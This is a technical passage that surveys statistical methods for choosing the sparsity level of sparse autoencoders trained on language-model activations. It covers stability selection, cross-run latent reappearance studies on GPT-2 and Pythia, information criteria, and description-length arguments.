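A connection's instability is 0.5 if it appears half the time, 0.18 if it appears 90% of the time, and zero if it always or never appears. Averaging over all possible connections gives the network's instability at that penalty.

StARS starts with a penalty strong enough to give an empty network, then weakens it until the instability reaches a limit, normally 0.05. It doesn't choose the penalty with the lowest instability, because an empty network is the same in every subsample and so perfectly stable. Very weak penalties also look stable, because nearly every connection is present every time. Liu and colleagues let the network grow until it reaches the limit because they would rather include some false connections, which later experiments can remove, than miss real ones, which are hard to recover.

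An SAE trainer could follow the same rule and choose the highest L0 at which the latents are still acceptably stable. The formula for instability needs changing, though, because a connection missing from every network counts as agreement, while a latent that appears in only one SAE is a complete disagreement.

### SAEs have no fixed list of candidates

Before comparing two SAEs, researchers have to match their latents, usually by the cosine similarity of the decoder directions. A common rule counts two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. Chance matches are very unlikely at that level, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But an equal mixture of two features at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so the rule would count a run that learned one pure feature and a run that learned the mixture as agreeing.

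The limit on false selections is also useless for a whole dictionary. Each training run returns all its latents, so q equals p. With 16,384 latents and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 16,384/0.8, or 20,480 false latents, which is more than the SAE has. To lower the limit to one, the trainer would have to fix a list of about 336 million candidate directions before training.

For a single token and a fixed dictionary, the decoder directions are a real list of candidates, but the limit's other assumptions still fail. If a solver picks 50 of 16,384 latents from half the coordinates of an activation vector, the limit is about 0.2 false latents. This assumes that the coordinates are independent observations, which they are not. It also assumes that all false latents are equally likely to be picked, but a latent similar to an active one is much more likely to be picked than the rest. Even if the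 limit held, it would apply only to the active latents on that token, not to the dictionary.

The SAE studies also differ from stability selection in what they vary. With the lasso, all the variation comes from the data, because the random start makes no difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), the two most detailed SAE studies, change only the random start and give every run the same tokens in the same order. They test whether a latent depends on the start, but not whether it would reappear with other text. Lim and colleagues note that sharing the data order probably makes their SAEs easier to match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the related question of how reproducibility depends on the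 amount of training data.

A closer equivalent of complementary pairs would be to split the tokens in half and train one SAE on each half. Ten pairs at each of five sparsity levels would take 100 runs on half the data, the same amount of training as 50 full runs.

### How often latents reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a k of 64, using a billion tokens per SAE. For each latent in one reference SAE, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a close match. This share estimates the latent's reappearance probability, the chance that an SAE trained from another random start has a close match for it. They call a latent stable if the share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

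The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same matches as allowing several latents to match the same one.

They then compared designs and sparsity levels on the same layer:

| SAE design | L0 | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
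| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 76.4% | 0.6% | 0.856 |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 0.862 |
| TopK | 48 | 56.0% | 8.0% | 0.882 |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 0.902 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 0.876 |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 62.4% | 4.9% | 0.841 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 60.2% | 3.8% | 0.902 |

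In TopK SAEs, raising k from 32 to 80 increases explained variance by 0.04 and lowers the share of latents that are stable by 12 percentage points. All these SAEs have the same width, so the number of stable latents also falls, from about 10,100 to 8,200. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that stronger sparsity leaves fewer ways to build an equally good dictionary.

Stability depends much less on L0 in JumpReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs. As L0 increases from 29 to 93, explained variance rises by 0.06, while the share of stable latents falls by only about 2 percentage points. The JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 reconstructs as well as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 80, and a larger share of its latents are stable. SAE design therefore affects stability at least as much as the sparsity level does, and a rule based on TopK results may not suit JumpReLU.

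HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary for many budgets, is also more stable than TopK with the same number of active latents, meaning that its latents are more consistent across random starts. They could still mix features, since every run could mix them in the same way.

More training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. With k at 64, it fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

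### Larger k, fewer shared latents

Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop on a smaller language model, Pythia-70M. They trained three TopK SAEs at each of three values of k, with 8,192 latents and a billion tokens. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs, and live if it fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens.

| k | Live latents | Stable latents |
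|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Dead latents account for only part of the collapse at k = 256, since only about 16% of the live latents were stable. Adjusting the matching threshold to suit each k didn't remove the gap either. But 256 is an extreme setting for this model, whose activation vectors have 512 coordinates. An SAE that can use half that many latents on each token is barely sparse, and many different dictionaries may reconstruct the activations about equally well. The result is a reason for caution about very high k, but it helps little in choosing between, say, 50 and 100.

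Stability also depends on training time. At k = 64 and k = 128, it rose steeply as training increased from 50 million tokens to a billion. Anyone comparing sparsity levels therefore has to check that each SAE has stopped improving, or the comparison will partly measure how quickly each one trains.

The earliest of these studies supports the same conclusion. According to Lim and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starts shared only about 30% of their latents. The overlap was smaller at higher k and larger after longer training, and TopK SAEs depended more on the random start than L1 SAEs with the same L0.

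A trainer can't reuse one study's target level of stability in another. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the third layer of Pythia-70M. At every k they tested from 40 to 320, fewer than 10% of the latents had a match of 0.7 or better in another run. Lim and colleagues found 64% at a k of 64, with the same layer and threshold. The SAEs differed in width, and other training details may also have mattered.

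Jedryszek and Crook tried to make SAEs more stable by adding a small penalty on the squared size of the weights. They counted a latent as stable only if both its encoder and decoder directions matched across runs. The penalty raised the stable share of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. It also killed most of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 latents alive at a k of 40, compared with all 16,384 without the penalty.

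Much of the improvement in the share comes from this smaller total. The number of shared latents grew from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to roughly 600 (about 35% of 1,699), far less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps largely by finding a better dictionary size, and that a smaller SAE without it would learn similar latents, though they didn't train one to check. If they are right, some of the instability in other studies may come from dictionaries that are too wide, not from a poor choice of k.

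### What the unstable latents represent

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could describe something real in a way that changes between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues first tested how much unstable latents matter. They removed a random set of stable latents from the SAE's code and measured how much explained variance fell, then did the same with four times as many unstable latents, which fire less often and more weakly. Removing the unstable latents lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. They found the same pattern when they inserted the reduced reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

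Many of the unstable latents respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr". Stable latents more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The removal test's score averages over tokens, so it gives little weight to latents that fire this rarely and doesn't show that they are unimportant on the few tokens where they do fire.

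The decoder directions of the unstable latents occupy fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents, at 59 to 65% of the number of coordinates compared with about 80%. They also occupy a similar subspace in each run, but each run divides it into different directions. A subspace computed from the unstable latents of one SAE accounts for those of another almost as well as that SAE's own subspace does.

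To check that this could happen with real features, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with a k of 8 recovered nearly all of the 80 in every run, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Although the 20 features were real and the SAEs found their plane, the directions learned within it varied between runs. The same ambiguity affects curved concepts such as the days of the week. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model has this cause.

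Stability selection has a similar problem when several variables carry the same information. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, simulated ten close copies of an important hidden variable. The lasso tends to pick one copy at random on each half of the data, so each copy is selected about a tenth of the time and all of them can miss the threshold, in which case the method drops the most important information in the dataset. Faletto and Bien solve this by grouping similar variables and counting how often the lasso selects at least one from each group.

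The equivalent for SAEs would be to count how often a subspace reappears, as well as how often each latent does. Without this, someone who chooses L0 by stability would treat an ambiguous choice of axes as a sign that L0 is too high. That may be acceptable for steering, which needs a direction that means the same thing in every run, but not for studying a concept that spans a plane.

Stability depends on the language model having learned something. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the autoencoder training on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, even though automatic explanations of latents from such a random model can still score well. Stable latents therefore reflect structure in the trained model's activations. This structure includes correlations between features, so a latent that mixes two correlated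 features can also be stable.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training several SAEs at every sparsity level multiplies the compute needed for a sweep, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents are stable from a single SAE. They used six measurements of each latent, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires, and how much the reconstruction error grows without it. A simple classifier trained on these measurements ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 86.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. How often a latent fires gave the right ranking 61.0% of the time by itself.

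The best single measurement, with a score of 0.816, was neighbor crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be the stable ones, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in how to place the directions.

This could have been a side effect of the matching, because a latent in a crowded region has more chances of being matched to a similar latent in another SAE. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fire. The typical correlation between a latent's activations and its match's was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match, so the matches are genuine. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run devotes latents to.

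Feature mixing might also contribute. If many latents contain some of the same common feature, their directions move closer together, and the same training incentive applies in every run. Some crowded latents would then be stable across runs but wrong. Testing this would require data with known features.

The classifier, which was trained on Pythia-70M, also works on other models. On two larger Pythia models, it did nearly as well as classifiers trained directly on those models. After Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements for GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.772 on that model, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on it.

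The classifier can't yet replace repeated runs for choosing k, however. A high score means the classifier ranks latents well within one SAE, but choosing k requires knowing the share of stable latents in each SAE. Lim and colleagues tested how well the classifier transfers between random starts, training lengths and models, but not between values of k. A classifier fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion, partly because stable latents were much rarer in the shorter runs. The share of stable latents also varies with k, so a similar loss of accuracy is likely when the classifier is applied to SAEs with a different k.

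### The most stable setting can be wrong

Choosing the most stable TopK SAE would mean a k of 32 in the results of Gerasimov and colleagues and 64 in those of Lim and colleagues. Each was the lowest k tested in its study, and an even lower one might have been more stable. The most stable SAE of any design in the GPT-2 comparison is the L1 SAE with 62 active latents, which also has the worst reconstruction.

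Low values of k are risky because the training objective favors mixing correlated features in every run. In the earlier example with two features and one active latent per sample, the SAE reconstructs every sample exactly with one latent along f₁ and another along f₁ + f₂. No other pair of directions does this, so every run that trains successfully will learn these two. Both latents have a reappearance probability of 100%, but the f₁ + f₂ latent is wrong. The usual rule would count it as a match for f₂, since their similarity is 0.71.

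Too high an L0 lowers stability, because many dictionaries then reconstruct well and separate runs can learn different ones. Stability is therefore more useful for detecting that L0 is too high than for confirming that it is high enough. Even so, a drop in stability is ambiguous, because it can also occur when the dictionary is too wide, training is too short, or the extra latents describe features that share a plane.

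A researcher could test this on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature data by training SAEs from several random starts at each L0 and plotting the agreement between runs next to their agreement with the true features. If the runs agree at an L0 of 5, where every latent is a mixture of features, high stability doesn't indicate whether an SAE is too sparse. If agreement falls only above the true L0 of 11, it could provide an upper limit on L0.

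### Using stable latents to build a dictionary

Stability selection was designed to choose variables, and it may be more useful for choosing latents than for choosing L0. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several SAEs and removed near-duplicates. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained it on about 2 million more tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and far fewer of its latents were unstable. An SAE built from the latents that reappeared least often did worse than one trained from a random start on the same number of tokens. On standard benchmarks, the new SAE was slightly better than the ordinary one at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can predict a labelled concept (0.673 against 0.656), and slightly worse at removing spurious correlations (0.258 against 0.269).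 The extra stability therefore came with little loss in performance, but it required training the original SAEs.

During the extra training, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Training on reconstruction error alone can therefore lead to unstable directions, and continuing it for a long time might undo some of the benefit.

The procedure doesn't choose k, because the new SAE uses the same k as the original ones. If k was too low, the first latents the procedure kept would be the mixtures that every run learned.

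### Combining stability with reconstruction

One way to avoid choosing the sparsest setting is to require good reconstruction as well as stability. Werner (2022) takes a similar approach to regression in *Loss-guided Stability Selection*. He points out that ordinary stability selection can keep no variables when the data are noisy. His version produces several candidate sets of stable variables and chooses the one that predicts held-out data best. An SAE's held-out reconstruction error generally has no minimum, so the trainer has to set a target for it instead.

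In the GPT-2 comparison, the selected k depends on the threshold the trainer sets. If at least 50% of latents must be stable, the least sparse TopK SAE that qualifies has a k of 64. Raising the requirement to 55% gives 48, and 60% gives 32. Setting a target for explained variance and taking the most stable TopK SAE that meets it also makes k depend on the target, with 0.88 giving 48 and 0.89 giving 64. As k increases, stability falls steadily and explained variance rises steadily, so both rules always select the SAE that only just meets the trainer's threshold.

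The combination is more useful for choosing between designs. With a target of 0.90 for explained variance, the choice is between TopK with 80 active latents and JumpReLU with 93. JumpReLU has 60.2% stable latents and TopK has 49.9%, which is a good reason to prefer JumpReLU unless the 13 extra active latents matter.

Biologists have used stability more successfully to choose the size of a learned dictionary. In 2016, *Stability-driven nonnegative matrix factorization to interpret spatial gene expression* introduced a method for describing images of gene activity as sums of a few non-negative patterns. For each candidate number of patterns, the method learns the patterns from several random starts and matches them between runs. It then chooses the number with the best agreement. For fruit-fly embryos, it chose 21 patterns. Gene interaction networks built from these patterns reproduced 10 of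 the 11 known links in a well-studied network, which is independent evidence that the patterns were meaningful.

Cahill, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions*, applied it to 4,345 genes in the mouse brain, with 100 runs for each number of patterns from 8 to 30. They chose 11 patterns, where instability was lowest, at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 30 patterns, the reconstructed images correlated better with the real ones (0.69 on average, compared with 0.62 for 11 patterns), but instability was 0.14.

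Unlike in the SAE comparisons, stability in the mouse brain data peaked inside the range tested, at 11 patterns. Using fewer patterns was less stable, probably because different runs combined the real patterns in different ways. But the number of patterns is closer to an SAE's width than to its L0, so the method is a better precedent for choosing the width. Researchers would have to extend the TopK sweep well below 32 to find out whether stability also peaks at some L0. They would still need to check any peak against other evidence, since one of the 11 stable patterns in the mouse brain appeared to be noise.

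## Can BIC or description length choose the penalty?

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores a model by how poorly it fits its own data, plus a fixed amount for each variable it uses. Description length adds a similar amount, measured in bits. Either score can be lowest at an intermediate L0, whereas held-out reconstruction error almost never is, and neither requires labels or repeated runs. But the right amount to add per variable depends on which part of an activation vector counts as noise, and there is no agreed way to decide that for a language model.

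### A penalty set by the noise

Suppose an activation vector contains no features, only independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Its projection onto any decoder direction of length one is then also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. But an SAE has m directions, and the largest of m such projections is usually a little below

σ√(2 ln m)

A latent with a weaker projection than this could easily be noise. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone used this threshold in 1994 to remove noise from signals, as Sardy, van Cutsem and van de Geer (2026) recount in *The Pivotal Information Criterion*. In a lasso whose loss uses half the squared error, the L1 penalty equals the threshold, λ = σ√(2 ln m). The SAE loss used so far has the full squared error, so an L1 penalty has to be twice as large, and a penalty on each active latent has to be the square of the threshold, 2σ² ln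 m.

The threshold is 4.4σ for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 4.7σ for one with 65,536. At 4.7σ, a vector of pure noise activates 0.08 latents on average. Quadrupling the width raises the threshold by 7%, while doubling σ doubles it, so the threshold depends much more on σ than on width.

### What counts as noise in an activation vector?

In a medical regression, σ might reflect errors in reading a patient's blood pressure. A language model's activation vectors have no such errors, because the same text gives the same vector apart from rounding. If rounding is the only noise, σ is close to zero, and the penalty would allow far too many latents.

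A trainer could instead treat everything the SAE fails to reconstruct as noise. Suppose an SAE with 65,536 latents explains 80% of the variance of activation vectors with 2,304 coordinates. Spreading the other 20% evenly over the coordinates gives a penalty per active latent of 0.19% of the total variance. If a denser SAE explains 90%, the penalty falls to 0.10%. A higher L0 therefore lowers the estimate of σ, which reduces the penalty and justifies an even higher L0. This definition also counts weak features and any structure too dense for a sparse code as noise.

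Noise could also mean whatever the model can lose without performing worse. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Structuring Sparsity* for DINOv3, a vision model. They rounded its activations more and more coarsely and checked how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance at recognizing and outlining objects hardly fell until the rounding had removed about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation could lose only about 10% of the variance and keep 95% of its accuracy. By this definition, the same activations contain about twice as much noise for recognizing and outlining objects as for estimating depth.

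The square-root lasso avoids having to estimate σ. It minimizes

‖y − Xβ‖ + λ Σ|β_j|

where the error is no longer squared. If the noise doubles, the error and the projections onto the predictors both double, so the right λ stays the same. With directions of length one, a latent stays at zero as long as the cosine similarity between its direction and the residual is below λ. For 2,304 coordinates and 65,536 latents, noise alone reaches a similarity of about 4.7/√2304, or 0.10, which gives the penalty directly. But the method still assumes that whatever the active latents leave over is noise, so it solves the problem of an unknown σ without saying what σ should measure.

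### AIC, BIC and extended BIC

Information criteria charge for each variable and estimate the noise from the residual. For a regression with n observations, let RSS_s be the lowest squared error that any s variables can achieve. Up to a constant, the score is

n ln(RSS_s / n) + s × (charge per variable)

and the analyst picks the s with the lowest score. The charge is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and ln n in BIC. Extended BIC adds a further 2γ ln C(p, s) to the BIC score, where C(p, s) is the number of ways to choose s variables from p candidates and γ is a number from 0 to 1.

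More data can lead to the right variables under BIC's penalty of ln n per variable, but not reliably under AIC's penalty of 2. A useless variable lowers the squared error by about σ² on average, however many observations there are, and by more than 2σ² about 16% of the time. AIC therefore continues to include useless variables even in huge samples. BIC includes them less and less often because its penalty grows with n, and it still includes real variables because the amount they reduce the squared error grows in proportion to n. Sardy and colleagues cite a 1984 proof by Ryuei Nishii that BIC finds the right variables in the limit, if the number of candidates stays fixed and the estimate of σ² is reliable. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) adds that the true model has to be among the candidates.

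To use these formulas with the lasso, an analyst also has to know how many parameters the fit uses, which is unclear because the lasso both selects variables and shrinks their coefficients. Hui Zou, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proved in 2007 that the lasso's degrees of freedom, which measure how closely the fitted values follow small changes in the data, equal its expected number of nonzero coefficients. When the decoder directions are at right angles, an active latent's value is the input's projection onto its direction, minus λ/2. When the input changes slightly, an active latent therefore changes one for one with its projection, while an inactive latent stays at zero.

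L0 is the right parameter count for an L1 penalty with an exact solver. Without the shrinkage that L1 causes, L0 is too low a count, because choosing the best latents also fits noise. On a vector of pure noise, one latent fixed in advance removes at most σ² of squared error on average, but the best of 65,536 removes about 18σ².

The table shows the criteria applied to a single token, for an SAE with a fixed dictionary, 2,304 coordinates and 65,536 latents, about 100 of which are active. The last column gives the number of latents that would pass on a vector of pure noise if each were tested separately against the criterion's penalty.

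| Criterion | Charge for the 100th latent | Required cut in the residual | Latents passing on pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 0.09% | about 5,150 |
| BIC | 7.7 | 0.34% | about 180 |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.5 | 14.2 | 0.62% | about 5 |
| Extended BIC, γ = 1 | 20.7 | 0.9% | 0.2 |
| Noise threshold | 22.2 | 0.96% | 0.1 |

BIC favors adding a latent if doing so reduces the residual by at least ln(2304)/2304, or about 0.34%. That would be a reasonable requirement for a few dozen candidates, but with 65,536 of them, more spurious latents than real ones could pass. Extended BIC with γ = 1 requires a reduction of about 0.9%, nearly the same as the noise threshold, because both account for the number of latents the solver can choose from.

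### Why BIC selects too much

Sardy and colleagues attribute BIC's failures in finite samples to its ln n penalty. Schwarz derived this penalty in 1978 as a large-sample approximation for comparing whole models, not for finding the exact set of variables that have an effect, and it doesn't account for the number of candidate variables. Finding the best subset of each size is also infeasible with many variables, so analysts have to add them one at a time.

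Their alternative, the Pivotal Information Criterion (PIC), sets the penalty by simulation. The analyst generates many responses of pure noise, finds for each one the smallest penalty that removes every variable, and uses the 95th percentile of those penalties. If the data are pure noise, PIC then selects no variables 95% of the time. The method transforms the loss so that the penalty doesn't depend on the noise level σ. For Gaussian noise and an L1 penalty, the result is the square-root lasso.

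In one test, five of 100 independent variables had real effects, some of them weak, and there were 100 observations.

| Method | Variables selected | Share that were false | Selected something from pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIC with L1 | 4.6 | 1% | 4% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.5 | 5.9 | 13% | 22% |
| BIC | 10.2 | 46% | 96% |
| Cross-validated lasso | 19.6 | 69% | 43% |

PIC missed about 9% of the real variables, while the other methods found all of them. On vitamin B2 data with 4,088 genes and 71 samples, BIC kept adding genes until it reached the limit of 40 that Sardy and colleagues had set. PIC selected six on average and predicted better. But PIC does worse when predictors are similar: when neighboring variables had a correlation of 0.8, a quarter of the variables it selected with an L1 penalty were false positives. This could be a problem for SAEs, because many of their dictionaries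 contain groups of similar directions.

Applying PIC to a trained SAE would take little computation. The trainer would generate about 2,000 noise vectors, record each one's highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction, and use the 95th percentile of these values as the penalty. For the sizes in the example, this is about 0.10. Running the square-root lasso on real tokens with this penalty would give an average number of active latents to compare with the SAE's L0. But the guarantee doesn't hold if the real residual isn't independent noise.

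### What the criteria would choose for GPT-2

The scores below give a rough idea of how the criteria behave. They use the explained variance of four TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 to measure stability. Each SAE has 16,384 latents, and the scores count the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 activation vector as the observations. Each column shows how far a score is above the lowest in that column.

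| k | Unexplained variance | AIC | BIC | Extended BIC, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.138 | 167 | 14 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.118 | 79 | 0 | 178 |
| 64 | 0.108 | 43 | 38 | 398 |
| 80 | 0.098 | 0 | 70 | 603 |

AIC is lowest for the densest SAE, extended BIC for the sparsest, and BIC for the one with k = 48. BIC's minimum depends on three assumptions that SAEs don't meet, so its position inside the range is less encouraging than it looks.

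The first is that the errors are independent and Gaussian. The coordinates of a residual are probably correlated, so 768 of them carry less information than 768 independent measurements. If they carry only as much as 400 independent measurements, BIC also picks k = 32.

The criteria also need a clear sample size, but BIC doesn't specify whether the sample is one token's coordinates or the whole dataset. Pooling a billion tokens gives 768 billion observations and raises BIC's penalty per active latent from 6.6 to 27.4, which again makes k = 32 the best of the four.

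The third assumption is a fixed dictionary, but BIC can also work when the directions are learned. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) covers factor analysis, where the loadings correspond to decoder directions. For p observed variables and q factors, the usual count of free loadings is pq − q(q − 1)/2, where the subtraction accounts for rotations that leave the fit unchanged. With this count and enough samples, BIC finds the right number of factors. However, the number of factors corresponds to an SAE's width, not to its L0. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) also uses extended BIC as one way to choose the number of latent variables in a layered model, though it prefers a faster method based on the data's spectrum.

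Learning the dictionary causes a more serious problem for choosing L0. When k is too low, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing correlated features, which improves its BIC even though the dictionary is wrong. BIC would probably still choose correctly on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature data, because the error should fall almost to zero at the true L0 of 11. Real activations are unlikely to have such a sharp drop in error.

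### From BIC to description length

Description length replaces the statistical argument with the problem of sending data to a receiver in as few bits as possible. Under an ideal code, an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a model that predicts the data well makes the message shorter. The sender also has to transmit the model, so a complicated model that predicts the data better doesn't always give the shortest total message.

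With n observations, the data determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so it only needs to be encoded to that precision, which takes about ½ log₂ n bits. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* gives the total description length for k parameters as the code length of the data under the fitted model, plus (k/2) log n, plus the code length needed to identify the model. Doubling the first two terms, with natural logarithms, gives BIC. Identifying which s of p variables are active takes log₂ C(p, s) bits, which corresponds to the extra term in extended BIC with γ = 1.

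Ramírez and Sapiro (2010) applied this to learned dictionaries in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, where MDL stands for minimum description length. To send a small patch of an image, they encode

1. the number of active directions, out of a dictionary of p, in log₂ p bits
2. which γ directions are active, in log₂ C(p, γ) bits
3. one bit for the sign of each active coefficient, and more for its size
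4. the remaining error in each pixel.

For each patch, their algorithm starts with no active directions, repeatedly adds the one that shortens the message most, and stops when no addition helps, so the number of active directions can differ between patches. The algorithm also removes directions from the dictionary if keeping them lengthens the average message. On natural images, it ended with 250 directions and used 4.08 bits per pixel, compared with 8 bits without compression, so the dictionary had captured real regularities.

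In a longer paper, *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) separate the error into measurement noise, which they assume is Gaussian with a known variance, and a heavier-tailed part that comes from the model's failures. For activation vectors, nearly all the error is of the second kind. Images also have a natural precision, since a pixel has only 256 possible values and the sender doesn't need to encode anything finer. Activations have no comparable limit except the number format in which the computer stores them.

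Description length leads back to the noise-based penalty. If the sender codes the error as Gaussian noise with variance σ², each unit of squared error costs 1/(2σ² ln 2) bits. A latent that costs c bits is then worth sending if it reduces the squared error by more than

λ = 2σ² c ln 2

Specifying one latent out of m takes log₂ m bits. Substituting this for c gives a penalty of 2σ² ln m, which is the square of the noise threshold. The two arguments therefore give the same penalty, and using either one requires a value for σ.

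### Description length for SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) brought the idea to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. The sender transmits each token's latent values, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation vector. If each value takes B bits and the dictionary has D latents, the message for a token takes at most about

L0(B + log₂ D)

bits. Lowering L0 usually requires a wider dictionary to keep the error the same, and each doubling of the width adds one bit per active latent. The shortest message is therefore a compromise between few latents and a small dictionary.

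Their example is a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value. Identifying each active latent takes another 14.6 bits, so the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. Doubling this SAE's width would shorten the message only if L0 fell to 62 or lower at the same error.

At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257, so naming one sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. They report a total of 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds these terms, giving 1 × (7 + 1,999), or about 2,006 bits. With the corrected total, the SAE still has the shortest message, but the extreme code is 1.4 times as long rather than 10 times, and it is now shorter than sending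 every coordinate.

The bits needed to send the dictionary are what rule out such codes. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out because they become negligible when spread over many tokens. That is true of the GPT-2 SAE, whose decoder would add about 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens, but not of a dictionary that stores one vector for every token in the data. Naming one of a billion stored vectors takes only 30 bits, but sending the dictionary takes another 5,376 bits per token.

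The comparison with dense activations is also uneven, as they acknowledge, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. With an ideal code, a sender who accepts a 7% error can code the coordinates directly in at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) bits each, or about 1,470 bits in total, which is close to the SAE's 1,405. A better code also shortens the SAE's message, to about 1,100 bits, because the order of the active latents doesn't matter. So the SAE probably does compress GPT-2's activations, but by much less than the difference between 5,376 and 1,405 bits.

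To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error, train SAEs of different widths and L0s that meet it, and reduce the precision of the latent values until the error starts to rise. They then calculate the length of each SAE's message from how often the latents take each value, and keep the SAE with the shortest message. They tried this with BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same test error, the message was shortest at an intermediate L0, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Denser SAEs had latents for small fragments, while sparser ones had latents resembling whole digits.

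This is the best evidence that description length can find a sensible sparsity level, since nobody chose the winning SAE by how its latents looked. But the SAEs were trained on pixels rather than a network's activations, and the preference for strokes over fragments is a visual judgement. The method also saves no computation, because it needs a sweep over both width and L0.

### When does a combined latent pay?

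An SAE can lower its L0 by learning latents for combinations of features, as with "blue square". Ayonrinde and colleagues call this feature splitting and use description length to decide when it is worthwhile. They compare an SAE with one latent each for features A and B to an SAE with the same error but three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both".

Let H(p) be the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability p has happened. If A and B have probabilities p_A and p_B and occur together with probability p_AB, the two messages take

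- H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits without splitting
- H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB) bits with splitting.

If A and B each occur on 10% of tokens and are independent, splitting lengthens the message from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, splitting shortens it to 0.859 bits. The two message lengths are equal when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens.

For rare features, the rule favours splitting once the two occur together about 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. Many pairs of concepts in ordinary text easily meet that condition. For example, if A and B each occur on 0.4% of tokens, close to the average firing rate of a latent in the GPT-2 SAEs, the rule favours splitting when B is present on only about 1% of the tokens where A is. The rule therefore does little to prevent combined latents in language models.

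The same problem affects the earlier example in which f₂ never occurs without f₁, and the mixed dictionary has latents along f₁ and f₁ + f₂. When f₁ occurs alone on 40% of samples and with f₂ on another 40%, the correct dictionary takes 1.69 bits and the mixed one takes 1.94, so description length selects the correct dictionary, unlike L0. But when each of these cases occurs on only 0.4% of samples, the correct dictionary takes 0.105 bits and the mixed one takes 0.075, so description length selects the mixed dictionary.

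A code that uses the hierarchy can reverse this. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest sending "bird" only when "animal" is active, which always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for birds and other animals. In the rare version of the example, such a code gives the correct dictionary the shorter description again, though by less than a thousandth of a bit. The preferred dictionary therefore depends on which codes the researcher allows.

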